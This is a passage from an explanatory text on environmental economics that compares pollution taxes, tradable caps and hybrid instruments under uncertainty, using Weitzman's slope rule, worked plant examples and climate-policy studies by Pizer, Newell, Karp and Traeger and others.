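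To measure the difference, Pizer adapted a model of the world economy and climate by the economist William Nordhaus. In the model, economic activity produces emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces output. Pizer treated 13 of its parameters as uncertain and sampled 8,000 possible futures. For each instrument, he then searched for the path of taxes or caps that gave the highest expected welfare. The caps used tradable permits, so the cuts were divided efficiently among firms. The gains below are in 1989 dollars, relative to doing nothing.

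| | Best tax | Best cap |
|---|---|---|
| Level in 2010 | About $7 per ton of carbon | 13 billion tons |
| Expected gain | $337 billion | $69 billion |
| Standard error from sampling | $21 billion | $16 billion |
| Expected gain from a policy for 2010 alone | $2.5 billion | $0.3 billion |

The best tax gained about five times as much as the best cap, a difference far too large to be due to sampling error. The best cap achieved little because it was so loose that emissions would have stayed below it anyway in more than three quarters of the simulated futures. A tighter cap, which held emissions at their 1990 level from 2010 onwards, lost about $3.4 trillion because it required enormous cuts in futures with rapid growth. A cap carries this risk when the cost of cuts rises steeply and baseline emissions are uncertain.

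Weitzman's formula correctly showed that the tax was better, but gave a poor estimate of its advantage. For 2010 alone, the formula put that advantage at about $10 billion, compared with $2.2 billion in the simulation. Pizer says the estimates differ because marginal cost is curved, its slope varies across possible futures, and a cap has no costs or benefits if emissions never reach it.

The inputs were very uncertain. Across the 8,000 futures, three degrees of warming reduced world output by between zero and 3.2 percent, and eliminating emissions cost between 2.7 and 13.3 percent. But Pizer assumed in all of them that damage grows roughly with the square of the temperature rise and that the marginal cost curve gets steeper as cuts deepen, so the simulations didn't test the shapes of these curves. He acknowledges that a new carbon-free technology could eventually flatten marginal cost. Long-lived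 investments also tie one year's cuts to the next, which makes a cap more attractive.

In *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, Newell and Pizer (1998) calculated how much steeper than estimated the marginal benefit curve would have to be for a cap to do as well as a tax. In their simpler model, it would have to be 7,300 times steeper over one year and 360 times steeper over 40 years. Ordinary errors in estimating climate damage are far smaller than that, but a threshold in the damage could make the curve that steep.

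### What a climate threshold would change

Pizer tested this in the 2003 paper by making damage rise increasingly steeply once warming passed three degrees. The simulations compared policies up to 2060 and assumed that emissions would then fall to a low level at no cost. With the original, gradual damage, the best tax produced a gain of $138 billion and the best cap $20 billion. The gains became equal only when damage was so steep that six degrees of warming would destroy almost half of world output. In the most extreme case, where warming of more than four degrees destroyed the whole economy, the best cap gained over $600 billion more than the best tax.

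Pizer plays down this last figure because both policies gained more than $34 trillion by preventing the catastrophe. The cap's lead never exceeded 10 percent in the simulations. The lead was small partly because a cap on emissions doesn't fix the temperature. Nobody knows exactly how much warming a given amount of carbon will cause, so a regulator has to set both the cap and the tax stricter than would usually be necessary.

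Percentages are a questionable measure here, however. In dollars, the cap's advantage in the catastrophic case ($600 billion) is about five times the tax's advantage in the gradual case ($118 billion). A regulator who took seriously a known threshold at three degrees would have good reason to worry about choosing a tax.

The threshold's location must also be known for the cap to have this advantage. If the threshold might lie almost anywhere, each further bit of warming adds a little to the chance of crossing it, and expected damage rises smoothly again. Pizer shows that with enough uncertainty about the location, the curve of expected damage has much the same gradual shape as the original one, though the damage is far greater. Newell and Pizer suggest that a distant threshold may call for a price now and a cap later, while an imminent one tends to require a cap immediately.

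### Choosing with only bounds on the slopes

A regulator who can't estimate the slopes precisely can still work through these questions:

1. How far could a price move the amount? Dividing the largest plausible cost shock by the smallest plausible slope of marginal cost gives an upper limit. If the regulator assumes too narrow a range, there may be a threshold just outside it that a price would cross.

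2. Does the harm jump at a known point within that range? If it does, a cap is usually safer. Overlooking the jump risks a price that lets the harm cross it. Assuming a jump where there is none risks paying heavily to meet an arbitrary limit.

3. What would it cost to do much more than planned? If further units cost about the same, a small mistake in a price can change the amount enormously. If they cost far more, a cap can force the regulated party to do very expensive clean-up.

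4. Is the regulator more likely to be wrong about the cost of each unit or about how much harm there would be without a rule? Steep costs make the choice of instrument almost irrelevant in the first case, but make a tight cap dangerous in the second.

5. Do the plausible ranges for the two slopes overlap? If they don't, the slope rule gives the answer. If they do, the regulator can calculate the largest loss that each choice risks.

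Suppose the slope of marginal benefit is between 1 and 2, and the slope of marginal cost is between 0.5 and 4. If unit costs may be 4 higher or lower than expected, the expected loss from choosing the price instead of the cap could be as high as 48, while the expected loss from choosing the cap instead of the price is at most 2. If instead the uncontrolled harm may be 4 units higher or lower than expected, these losses could be as high as 12 for the price and 24 for the cap. To minimize the largest possible expected loss, the regulator should choose the cap in the first situation and the price in the second.

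## When the slope rule gives the wrong answer

The slope rule favours a price when the slope of marginal benefit (b) is smaller than the slope of marginal cost (c). The rule can give the wrong answer even when the regulator knows both slopes exactly. Its derivation assumed that the cost shock is unrelated to benefits, that the plant responds to a price by a known amount, and that there is only one plant. It also assumed that the harm ends with the year, that the regulator never revises the rule, and that the plant can't change its technology. Each of these assumptions fails somewhere in practice, and the corrected test depends on which one fails.

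### Costs and benefits that move together

In the derivation, the term −αβ/C″ averaged out to zero because the cost shock α and the benefit shock β were independent. Weitzman gives the correction for dependent shocks in a footnote:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²) − cov(α, β)/C″

The covariance, cov(α, β), is the average of α times β. It is positive if clean-up tends to be worth more than expected when it costs more than expected. A plant that faces a price cleans up less when its costs rise, and with a positive covariance, that tends to be when clean-up is worth more to the people downwind.

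When marginal benefit is 60 − q, marginal cost is 20 + 3q, and the cost shock is 12 up or down, Δ is +16. If a benefit shock always accompanies the cost shock, it changes the ideal amount of cleanup but not what the plant does. When costs are high, the plant still cleans up 10 units under the order and 6 under the payment of 50. Each policy's loss is the same as in the high-cost case when costs are low and the benefit shock has the opposite sign.

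| Change in marginal benefit when costs are high | Ideal clean-up | Loss under the order | Loss under the payment | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 6 | 32 | 0 | +32 |
| 0 | 7 | 18 | 2 | +16 |
| +4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| +12 | 10 | 0 | 32 | −32 |

A benefit shock one third the size of the cost shock is enough to cancel the price's advantage, even though marginal cost is three times as steep as marginal benefit. More generally, let φ (phi) be the average rise in marginal benefit that accompanies a rise of 1 in marginal cost, which is cov(α, β)/σ². Rearranging the formula shows that the price is better only if

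b/c < 1 − 2φ.

If φ is more than one half, the cap is better even when marginal benefit is perfectly flat.

For two decades, environmental economists mostly held that uncertainty about benefits was irrelevant to the choice. But Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, found that plausible values of the covariance can reverse the usual recommendation. One of his examples is ground-level ozone, which forms in sunlight. Sunny days make ozone harder to control and also bring people outdoors to breathe it, so the costs and benefits of control rise together. Stranlund (2015), in *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies*, adds that when the shocks are correlated, constant marginal damage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tax to be the best instrument. The table's top row shows that it isn't necessary, since the payment there produces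 the ideal amount even though marginal benefit slopes, because benefits fall by just enough when costs rise.

It is less clear how often this matters. Pizer and Prest (2016), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, accept that correlation can overwhelm the slope rule in theory but say that nobody has shown it to matter in practice. A regulator can check for such a correlation by listing the events that would make clean-up unexpectedly expensive and asking whether any of them would also change the harm.

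### A plant whose response is hard to predict

When the regulator doesn't know the slope of marginal cost, it doesn't know how strongly the plant will respond to a given price or cost shock. In Weitzman's formula, this uncertainty multiplies the expected loss of benefit under a price by 1 + δ², where δ² is the variance of the plant's response relative to its average. The price is therefore better only if c is greater than b(1 + δ²), so this kind of uncertainty always shifts the comparison towards the cap.

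Suppose b is 1, and raising the payment by 1 leads the plant to clean up either 0.4 or 1.2 more units, with equal probability. The average response is 0.8, so the slope is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the slope rule favours the price. For a cost shock of 4, the price's advantage under the rule is 1.28. But the response is 50 percent above or below its average, so δ² is 0.25, b(1 + δ²) is also 1.25, and the advantage disappears. The shock moves clean-up by either 1.6 or 4.8 units. Compared with the average movement of 3.2, the larger movement adds more damage than the smaller one saves, because losses grow with the square of the distance.

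The regulator has to average the plant's possible responses here, not its possible slopes. The two slopes in the example, 2.5 and 0.83, average 1.67, which would make the price look better than it does at 1.25, when in fact it has no advantage.

If uncertainty about the slope of marginal benefit is unrelated to the plant's costs, it has no comparable effect, because only the average slope enters the formula. The plant's response is hardest to predict when the regulator has never seen the industry face a price.

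### Many plants with different shocks

With several plants, what matters is how far their costs move together. Weitzman considers n similar plants whose cost shocks each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ (rho) with one another. A correlation of 1 means that all the plants have the same shock, and 0 means that one plant's shock gives no information about another's. His formula can be rearranged as

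Δₙ = σ²/(2C″) + [B″σ²/(2C″²)] × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Here C″ is the slope of marginal cost for the whole group when the plants share the work equally. The expected cost saving is the same as with one plant, because each plant still does more when its own costs are low. But the expected loss of benefit is smaller, because the benefit depends only on total clean-up, and one plant's cutback partly offsets another's expansion.

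The next table splits the plant for which the quantity order was better into several plants. Marginal benefit has a slope of 3, the group's marginal cost has a slope of 1, and each plant's shock is 4 up or down. The table compares the price with a separate fixed quota for each plant.

| Number of plants | Δ if ρ = 0 | Δ if ρ = 0.25 | Δ if ρ = 0.5 | Δ if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16 | −16 | −16 | −16 |
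| 4 | +2 | −2.5 | −7 | −16 |
| 100 | +7.8 | +1.8 | −4.1 | −16 |

With independent shocks, the price is better once there are four plants, but with a correlation of 0.5 it is never better, however many plants there are. As n grows, the test approaches c > ρb, so in a very large industry the price is better only if ρ is below c/b, which is one third here. Shocks to plants that use the same technology and buy the same fuel will have a correlation close to 1. Weitzman gives the example of sulphur dioxide, where the case for prices is stronger if the emissions come from three distinct types of emitter with independent technologies than if they come from one large source.

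He also warns that a price isn't necessarily better even when there are many plants. A price ensures that the plants produce their total output at the lowest cost, but that total may be badly wrong.

The price's advantage also depends on comparing it with separate quotas. If the plants can trade their quotas, the cap divides the work as cheaply as the price does, and the group behaves like a single plant whose shock is the average of the individual shocks. The original slope rule applies again. With four independent plants, the price beats separate quotas by 2 but loses to a tradable cap by 4.

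If producers cannot trade and their shocks are independent, the regulator can choose an instrument for each producer separately. Weitzman imagines a fishery with a large lake and a small, prolific pond. If the cost of catching another fish is nearly constant in the lake but rises steeply in the pond, the regulator may do best to set a quota for the lake and a price for the pond.

### Harm that accumulates and shocks that last

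Carbon dioxide seemed to be an easy case for the slope rule because one year's emissions add so little to the amount in the atmosphere. But whatever a plant emits this year stays there for many years, so the effects of a mistake do too. Newell and Pizer adjust the slope rule for this. In their model, the price is better if

c > b × persistence factor × correlation factor.

The persistence factor adds up the future losses from a unit of error this year. It equals (1 + r)/[(1 + r) − (1 + g)(1 − d)²], where r is the discount rate, g is the yearly growth in the slope of marginal benefit, and d is the share of the accumulated pollutant that decays each year. For carbon dioxide, they set these at 5 percent, 2.5 percent and 0.83 percent, which gives a factor of about 25. They estimate that the yearly marginal cost curve is about 184,000 times as steep as the marginal benefit curve. Dividing by 25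 gives the ratio of 7,300 that they report for a one-year rule.

The correlation factor allows for cost shocks that last. Under a price, a plant whose costs stay high emits too much year after year, so the errors build up in the atmosphere when they might otherwise have cancelled out. The factor is 1 in the first year, when there are no earlier errors. Newell and Pizer assume a correlation of 0.8 between one year's cost shock and the next, which raises the factor towards about 9 over time, far too little to overturn a margin in the thousands. They estimate the advantage of a tax at $520 million for a single year and $35 billion over 40 years, in 1998 dollars.

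They also offer a test for regulators who can't agree on the damage from climate change. A marginal benefit curve steep enough to make a cap better would also justify very deep emissions cuts immediately. A regulator who plans only moderate cuts is therefore acting as if the curve were flat, and should choose a tax. They found that this held across a wide range of assumptions whenever the best cut was below about 40 percent, unless the existing stock of the pollutant was small or benefits and costs diverged quickly.

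Newell and Pizer's regulator sets the rule for every year in advance. Parsons and Taschini (2011), in *The role of stocks and shocks concepts in the debate over price*, consider a regulator who sees the first year's costs and then chooses again. They argue that the usual graph, with its nearly flat marginal benefit curve, holds later emissions fixed. This assumption is roughly right if the cost shock is temporary. A permanent shock changes the emissions the regulator will want in every later year, and therefore the value of cutting emissions now.

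Suppose damage depends on total clean-up over ten years. Each unit of clean-up lowers the value of the next by 1, whichever year it happens in, and marginal cost rises by 3 with each unit cleaned up in the same year. In the first year, marginal cost turns out to be 12 higher than expected. The regulator learns this at the end of the year and chooses the best amount of clean-up for each of the remaining nine years.

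| How long the shock lasts | Ideal change in first-year clean-up | Change under the order | Change under the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | −3.7 | 0 | −4 |
| All ten years | −0.9 | 0 | −4 |

If costs return to normal, the regulator can spread most of the missing clean-up over the next nine years, so it makes sense for the plant to cut its clean-up sharply, as it does under the payment. If costs stay high, clean-up will be lower in later years too, so more pollution will accumulate and each unit of clean-up in the first year becomes more valuable. In the example, the marginal benefit of first-year clean-up rises by 9 when marginal cost rises by 12. That makes φ equal to 0.75, above the limit of one half, so the order is better even though marginal cost is three times as steep as marginal benefit within a year.

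Parsons and Taschini conclude that with permanent shocks, the regulator should compare the benefit and cost of total clean-up over the whole period. In the example, the marginal cost of total clean-up, spread over ten years, rises by only 0.3 per unit, compared with a benefit slope of 1, so a steep short-run marginal cost curve is not a reason to choose a tax in this case.

Karp and Traeger apply this reasoning to climate policy. They consider technology shocks, such as an unexpectedly good battery, that lower the cost of cutting emissions now and in the future. Since future emissions will be lower, a ton emitted today will do less damage, so the marginal benefit of cutting emissions falls along with the marginal cost. This correlation arises because the pollutant accumulates and the technology persists, whereas the one in Stavins's ozone example depends on the weather. For this case, Karp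 and Traeger derive the test b/c < 1 − 2φ, where b now covers all the future damage from a unit emitted today.

In the full model, φ also depends on how quickly an innovation spreads. If few firms adopt it at first, it barely lowers today's costs but is strong evidence that costs will fall later. The ideal amount of clean-up today then changes little, or even falls, when clean-up becomes cheaper. A cap keeps the amount of clean-up fixed, so it comes closer to this ideal than a tax does. At one speed of adoption, the cap matches the ideal exactly.

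Karp and Traeger assume the regulator revises the rule every five years and discounts the future at 1.5 percent a year. The table shows how slowly firms must adopt new technology for a cap to be better than a penalty.

| Scenario | Share of an innovation adopted within five years, below which the cap is better |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 percent |
| More warming per ton emitted | 53 percent |
| Damage that rises more sharply with warming | 80 percent |
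| Both | The cap is always better |

They estimate from data on patents and emissions that the actual share is about 30 percent. At that share, the penalty and the cap perform close to equally in their baseline scenario, and the cap does better in the other three. With a discount rate of 0.5 percent, the cap is better in all four scenarios at any speed of adoption. These results also undermine Newell and Pizer's test for moderate cuts, because the best cut for 2020 ranged from 27 to 45 percent across the four scenarios.

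The disagreement is mostly about which shocks matter and how much weight to give the future. Newell and Pizer discount at 5 percent and let cost shocks fade, while Karp and Traeger use much lower discount rates and study only shocks that never fade. Karp and Traeger justify leaving out recessions and other passing shocks by arguing that a regulator can observe them and tie the rule to them, whereas new technology is harder to observe. If most of the uncertainty about costs comes from passing shocks that the regulator hasn't allowed for, the case for a tax remains strong. To tell whether shocks are passing or lasting, a regulator can ask whether an unexpectedly high cost this year would change its forecast of costs ten years from now.

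### Rules that the regulator revises

Revising a rule can also make a cap work better if firms may save permits for later or borrow them from future years. Pizer and Prest show that such a cap can produce the ideal amount in every period, even though the regulator always acts on old information.

In the earlier plant example, the marginal benefit of clean-up is 60 − q and the marginal cost is 20 + 3q, plus or minus 12. The ideal amount of clean-up is 7 units if costs are high and 13 if they are low. Now the shock lasts for two years, and the regulator learns it after setting the first year's rule but before setting the second's. It orders 10 units for the first year. If costs turn out to be high, it orders only 4 for the second, for a total of 14. The plant expects this, and because its marginal cost rises with each unit, it saves money by spreading the work evenly. It does 7 units in each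 year, putting off 3 of the first year's units until the second. If costs are low, the regulator orders 16 units for the second year and the plant does 13 in each.

A payment can't do this, because the plant responds to the first year's payment of 50 by cleaning up 6 or 14 units, whatever it expects the payment to be later. In the second year the regulator corrects the payment to 53 or 47, and the plant does the ideal amount of cleanup. The payment therefore loses 2 in the first year, while the cap loses nothing. Without borrowing and saving, the cap would lose 18 in the first year, and the payment would again be better by 16.

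In general, the advantage of prices over a revisable, tradable cap is

Δ = −[σ_β² + (b/c)²σ²]/[2(b + c)],

where σ_β² is the variance of the benefit shock. This is never positive. Uncertainty about benefits now counts against the price, because news about the harm changes what firms expect the next cap to be, and so changes what a permit is worth today. A tax stays where it is until the regulator changes it.

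The result requires a regulator who revises the cap in the public interest. Suppose instead that lobbying or a court ruling leads the regulator to act as if marginal benefit were higher or lower than it is. Pizer and Prest call this political noise. Under a tradable cap, firms respond to the expected mistake before it takes effect, while a tax at least delays it. If the noise has variance σ_ε², the formula becomes

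Δ = [σ_ε² − σ_β² − (b/c)²σ²]/[2(b + c)].

In the example, noise of 4 up or down makes the two instruments equal, and anything larger favours the price.

Both kinds of revision occurred in the American market for sulphur dioxide permits. In 2004, regulators began to discuss stricter limits for 2010, based on new evidence about health. Firms anticipated the change and the price of existing permits rose, so it began to reflect the new evidence years before the limits were due. From 2006, the government reconsidered the plan, courts struck it down, and the permit price eventually fell to almost nothing. Under a tax, the price would not have risen early in response to the evidence, but it would not have collapsed either. Pizer and Prest leave open which effect was larger.

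For climate policy, Pizer and Prest estimate that a revisable, tradable cap would be worth $175 million more than a tax if the regulator revised the rule every year. The advantage would be $2.4 billion per five-year period with revisions every five years, and $25.5 billion per twenty-year period with revisions every twenty years. These figures leave out political noise and rest on a single revision of the American government's estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, which rose from $24 to $37 in three years. If marginal benefit is flat, the tax is better whenever political noise varies more than real news about the damage, a condition they consider plausible. Karp and Traeger object that this model treats the damage from a ton as a random number unaffected by past emissions, and so leaves out the accumulation that makes climate change difficult.

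Firms must also expect the regulator to correct the cap, and they must be able to borrow permits as well as save them. Many systems restrict borrowing. When costs or benefits are changing over time, the regulator may also need to set an exchange rate between this year's permits and next year's, which few have tried.

### Plants that choose their technology

The slope of marginal cost depends partly on which equipment a company installs. A power company can install cheap equipment that removes a little pollution but becomes expensive to push further, or costly equipment that can remove much more at a nearly constant cost per unit. If it chooses after the regulator has announced a penalty or a cap, the slope may depend on which one the regulator announced.

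*Prices vs. Quantities with Endogenous Cost Structure* (Storrøsten, 2014) models this choice. A plant pays k/(2c) in advance for equipment whose marginal cost has slope c, so flatter costs require a larger investment. Under a price, flatter costs let the plant clean up more when doing so is cheap and less when it is expensive. The plant keeps the savings but ignores the loss to people downwind when total clean-up varies more, so it buys equipment that is too flexible. Under a tradable cap, total clean-up is fixed, and the plant's choice is also the best one for society.

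The regulator can reduce the problem by offering a lower price, but then expected clean-up is too low. If k is 900 for the plant with slopes of 1 and 3, the plant would choose a slope of 3 under an order for 10 units. The best price then falls from 50 to about 47.5, which is below the expected marginal benefit of about 49.5 at the resulting level of clean-up.

For a single plant, Storrøsten's test simplifies. Let A be the gap between the marginal benefit and the expected marginal cost of the first unit, which is 40 in both pollution cases. The cap is better if

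A > √k + √(k − σ²).

In the case that favoured the price, the right-hand side is about 57.5, so the price is still better, but its advantage falls from 16 to 15.7. In the case that favoured the order, k is 100 and the right-hand side is about 19.2. The order's advantage rises from 16 to 16.9.

The slope of marginal benefit doesn't appear in this test, and Storrøsten concludes that economists have exaggerated its importance. The slope drops out because the plant adapts to it. When marginal benefit is steeper, the regulator asks for less clean-up, the plant buys less flexible equipment, and marginal cost becomes steeper in the same proportion. If the shock is small, the test is nearly the same as applying the slope rule to the marginal cost slope the plant will choose under a cap. It is therefore a mistake to measure that slope on equipment the plant is about to replace.

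Storrøsten calibrated the model to the European Union's plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2020. Expected welfare was 1.2 percent higher under tradable quantities than under a price. He cautions against giving this figure much weight because the model is so simple.

### Which way each condition pushes

The last column shows how each condition shifts the choice compared with the plain slope rule, under which the price is better if b < c.

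| Condition | The price is better if | Pushes towards |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up is worth more when it costs more (φ above zero) | b/c < 1 − 2φ | Cap |
| Clean-up is worth less when it costs more (φ below zero) | b/c < 1 − 2φ | Price |
| The plant's response to a price is uncertain | b(1 + δ²) < c | Cap |
| Many plants have partly independent costs and separate quotas | b[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n] < c | Price |
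| The same plants can trade their quotas | b < c | Neither |
| Harm accumulates and cost shocks fade | b × persistence factor × correlation factor < c | Cap, though too weakly to overturn Newell and Pizer's case for a carbon tax |
| Harm accumulates and cost shocks last | b/c < 1 − 2φ, where φ includes the effect on later years | Cap |
| Harm accumulates and new technology spreads slowly | The same test, with a larger φ | Cap |
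| The regulator revises the rule on good evidence, and firms can save and borrow permits | Never | Cap |
| Political noise drives the revisions | σ_ε² > σ_β² + (b/c)²σ² | Price |
| The plant chooses its technology after seeing the rule | A < √k + √(k − σ²) | Cap, often only slightly |

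## Combining a price with a cap, or replacing both

The slope rule compares one price with one cap, but a regulator can also combine them or replace both with a charge that varies with the harm. Weitzman set such options aside in 1974 as too costly. Two years later, the economists Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed a combination that is hardly more complicated than a cap.

### A cap with a charge above it and a payment below it

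In *Effluent Charges and Licenses Under Uncertainty* (1976), Roberts and Spence have the regulator issue permits for a fixed amount of pollution. A firm pays a charge on each unit it emits beyond what its permits allow, and receives a payment for each permit it leaves unused.

The plant that would emit 30 units of smoke if left alone has a marginal clean-up cost of 20 + 3q, plus or minus 12, and the marginal benefit of clean-up is 60 − q. Suppose the regulator issues permits for 20 units of smoke, charges 53 for each unit above that, and pays 47 for each unused permit. If costs are high, the tenth unit of clean-up would cost the plant about 62, so it stops at 7 units, where 32 + 3q = 53, and pays the charge on 3 extra units of smoke. If costs are low, it cleans up 13 units, where 8 + 3q = 47, and collects 47 for each of 3 unused permits. Both are the ideal amounts. Average net benefit is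 218, compared with 216 under a payment of 50 for every unit of clean-up and 200 under an order to clean up 10 units.

The best combination always does at least as well as the better of a price or a cap alone. If the regulator makes the charge prohibitive and sets the payment at zero, the combination works as a pure cap. If it sets both at 50, an extra unit of smoke costs the plant 50 whether or not it has permits to spare, so the number of permits no longer affects what the plant does, and it faces a pure price. In a 2018 footnote, Weitzman acknowledged that such combinations must beat both pure instruments and credited Roberts and Spence with the idea.

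The combination matches the ideal exactly only because this example has two possible costs and two prices to fit to them. If the cost shock were instead equally likely to be −12, −6, 0, 6 or 12, the best charge would be 52.25 and the best payment 47.75.

| Instrument | Average loss compared with the ideal |
|---|---|
| Order for 10 units of clean-up | 9 |
| Payment of 50 per unit | 1 |
| Permits for 20 units of smoke, with the charge and payment | 0.1 |

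A small loss remains because the same charge applies to both shocks. The plant cleans up slightly too much when the shock is 6 and slightly too little when it is 12.

A combination is also useful when the harm has a threshold. In the earlier example, smoke closes a road if clean-up falls below 9 units. The order to clean up 10 units gave an average net benefit of 200, and the best payment gave 198. The regulator can instead issue permits for 21 units of smoke, forbid anything above that, and pay 47 for each unused permit. The plant then cleans up 9 units when costs are high and 13 when they are low. The road stays open in both cases, and the average net benefit rises to 214.

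When many firms trade permits, the permit price stays between the payment and the charge, because no firm will sell a permit for less than the payment or buy one for more than the charge. Between those limits the system works like a cap, and at either limit it works like a tax. Karp and Traeger (2025), in *Smart Cap*, describe California's carbon market as a partial example, in which the government commits to selling permits at a ceiling price and buying them at a floor price. They warn that keeping the price within the limits may be difficult when marginal harm is nearly flat, because the government would have to buy or sell a great many permits.

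### A charge that follows the harm

A regulator could add more steps. Karp and Traeger cite Requate and Unold, who showed in 2001 that options on permits can make the price rise in steps along the marginal harm curve. With enough steps, the price follows the curve. Kaplow and Shavell proposed achieving this without the steps, through a tax schedule equal to the harm.

In the plant example, the regulator would pay the plant what each unit of clean-up is worth to the people downwind, which is about 60 for the first unit, 50 for the tenth and 46 for the fourteenth. The total payment for q units is 60q − q²/2, the same as the total benefit, so the plant's profit equals society's net benefit. By maximising its profit, the plant also maximises net benefit, whatever its costs turn out to be. It cleans up 7 units if costs are high and 13 if they are low, instead of 6 or 14 under a flat payment of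 50 per unit.

The regulator can write this schedule without knowing anything about costs, not even their probabilities. Kaplow and Shavell base their objection to Weitzman's case for quantities on this point. A quota is an extreme schedule, with no charge up to the limit and an unlimited charge beyond it, and real harm seldom has that shape. Where harm does jump, as with the road, the schedule can include the jump. The plant would then lose 40 if it let clean-up fall below 9 units, and would choose 9 when costs are high.

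They also addressed uncertainty about the harm. A regulator can set the schedule equal to expected harm, and a state that must use a single rate can change it on learning that the rate no longer matches marginal harm.

### What the regulator must know to write the schedule

The regulator can set an order or a flat payment by finding the one point where marginal benefit meets expected marginal cost, but the schedule requires an estimate of marginal benefit at every amount the plant might choose. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, cites Baumol and Oates's complaint that regulators struggle to put a reasonable money value on marginal damage at all.

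A rough schedule can still be better than none, so this objection is weaker than it looks. Suppose the regulator pays according to 60 − q, but marginal benefit is really 80 − 3q. The plant still does 7 or 13 units when it should do 8 or 12, and the loss is 3 in each state. The order for 10 and the payment of 50 each miss the best amount by 2 units and lose 12 in each state. If marginal benefit is instead flat at 50, the schedule loses only 1.5, while the order loses 24.

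The schedule has more trouble when costs and benefits move together. Suppose marginal benefit is 4 higher when costs are 12 higher, and 4 lower when they are 12 lower. The ideal amounts are now 8 and 12 units. To get them, the regulator has to pay 56 for the eighth unit and 44 for the twelfth, so the payment must fall by 3 per unit, although the marginal benefit curve falls by only 1. With φ again standing for the rise in marginal benefit that accompanies a rise of 1 in marginal cost, the correct schedule has a slope of

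(b + cφ)/(1 − φ).

When φ reaches 1, the slope is infinite and the correct schedule is an ordinary cap. The ideal quantity is then 10 units whatever the costs. A regulator who paid according to 60 − q would lose 18 in each state, while one who ordered 10 units would lose nothing.

Karp and Traeger use this steeper schedule to restate the original slope rule. A single tax beats a single cap if and only if marginal cost is steeper than the correct schedule. In the plant example with φ equal to one third, both slopes are 3, so the two instruments tie. When φ is below 1, the restated rule agrees with the test b/c < 1 − 2φ, but it also gives the regulator a target, the schedule itself, when neither a single tax nor a single cap is good enough.

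### Several firms that share the harm

Kaplow and Shavell's schedule is simple when one plant causes all the harm, but when several plants contribute, the harm from one plant's smoke depends on how much the others emit.

Suppose two plants share the clean-up, each with a marginal cost of 20 + 6q and its own shock of 12 up or down. The marginal benefit of their combined clean-up is 60 minus the total. The regulator could assume that both will do the same amount and pay each a marginal rate of 60 − 2q for its own clean-up. If both have high costs, each does 3.5 units, and the total of 7 is ideal. But if one has high costs and the other low costs, the first stops at 3.5 units, where its marginal cost is 53, and the second stops at 6.5, where its marginal cost is 47. The total of 10 is right, but it would cost 1.5 less if they did 3 and 7 units. A flat price would avoid this waste because both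 plants would face the same rate. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, find that the best schedule is therefore steeper when the regulator is less sure of total costs, and flatter when firms differ more in ways it can observe.

The regulator could instead make the rate depend on total clean-up, so that both plants receive 60 minus the total for each unit. That would give the ideal outcome, but each plant would have to decide how much to clean up before knowing the rate. Karp and Traeger call this schedule a "smart tax" and consider it useful for teaching but impractical, because nobody observes total emissions in time. In an earlier version of their paper (2021), they point out that a firm knows little about the technology in other industries, so it can't predict the total either. Someone would have to ask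 every firm how much it would emit at each possible price and then work out the rate.

The difficulty depends on the number of firms. Karp (2025), in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation*, studies polluters, such as large firms or countries in a climate agreement, who each suffer from the group's total emissions and have imperfect information about their own costs. In a permit market, each asks for fewer permits to push down the price, which misallocates the permits. Under an ordinary tax, each takes some account of the damage it does to itself. With a small or moderate number of polluters, a tax on total emissions requires no more information than either of these policies. At the right rates, it leads them to act as they would if each were maximising the welfare of the whole group. The objection from shared harm is therefore strong for the European carbon market,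 with its thousands of emitters, and much weaker for an industry with five firms.

### A cap that adjusts to the permit price

For large markets, Karp and Traeger propose using the trading price of emission certificates to reveal the cost of clean-up, which the regulator doesn't know. The regulator issues a fixed number of certificates and announces in advance how much each will allow its holder to emit at any given trading price. If clean-up turns out to be expensive, firms bid up the price and each certificate allows more emissions, and the reverse happens if it turns out to be cheap.

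Let N be the number of certificates, p the price of one certificate, and r(p) the smoke that each one allows. A unit of smoke then costs a firm p/r(p), and total smoke is N × r(p). The regulator chooses r so that, at every price, the cost of a unit of smoke equals the marginal harm at that total:

p/r(p) = marginal harm at N × r(p).

In the plant example, the marginal harm of E units of smoke is 30 + E, since clean-up is 30 − E. With 20 certificates, the equation gives r(p) = [√(900 + 80p) − 30]/40.

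| Costs | Price of a certificate | Smoke allowed per certificate | Cost of a unit of smoke | Total smoke | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60.95 | 1.15 | 53 | 23 | 7 |
| As expected | 50 | 1 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Low | 39.95 | 0.85 | 47 | 17 | 13 |

Clean-up is ideal in every row, and would be for any other shock. The formula uses only the marginal harm curve, so the regulator needs no information about costs. The regulator also doesn't have to buy or sell permits after the start, as it would with a price floor and ceiling. It can give certificates away if that helps win support.

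Under an ordinary cap, a firm that cuts its emissions out of conscience frees permits for other firms, so total emissions stay the same. Here the firm's cut lowers the certificate price, which lowers the cap, so total emissions fall by part of the amount the firm cut.

The drawback is that a certificate no longer allows a known amount of smoke. Karp and Traeger compare it to the quotas common in fisheries, which entitle the holder to a share of a catch that varies each year, and they expect traders to offer contracts for fixed amounts. They also suggest simpler versions that keep ordinary permits. The regulator could base this year's cap on last year's average price, or sell fewer permits after an auction with a low price. These versions adjust the number of permits late, but firms would anticipate the adjustment.

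A firm large enough to move the certificate price would emit less than it should, because a lower price saves it money on all its emissions. The regulator can correct for this by making the allowance shrink faster as the price falls, so that pushing the price down costs the firm more.

When cost shocks last and pollution accumulates, the certificate formula must follow the steeper schedule from the previous discussion, not the marginal harm curve. In one of Karp and Traeger's climate scenarios, three degrees of warming costs 5 percent of world output and about a quarter of firms adopt an innovation within five years. The cap should shrink in that scenario when the certificate price rises, because a high price is mainly evidence that future technology will be worse than expected, and so that a ton emitted today will do more harm. A regulator who looked only at the nearly flat harm curve would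 expand the cap instead.

### Saving and borrowing permits

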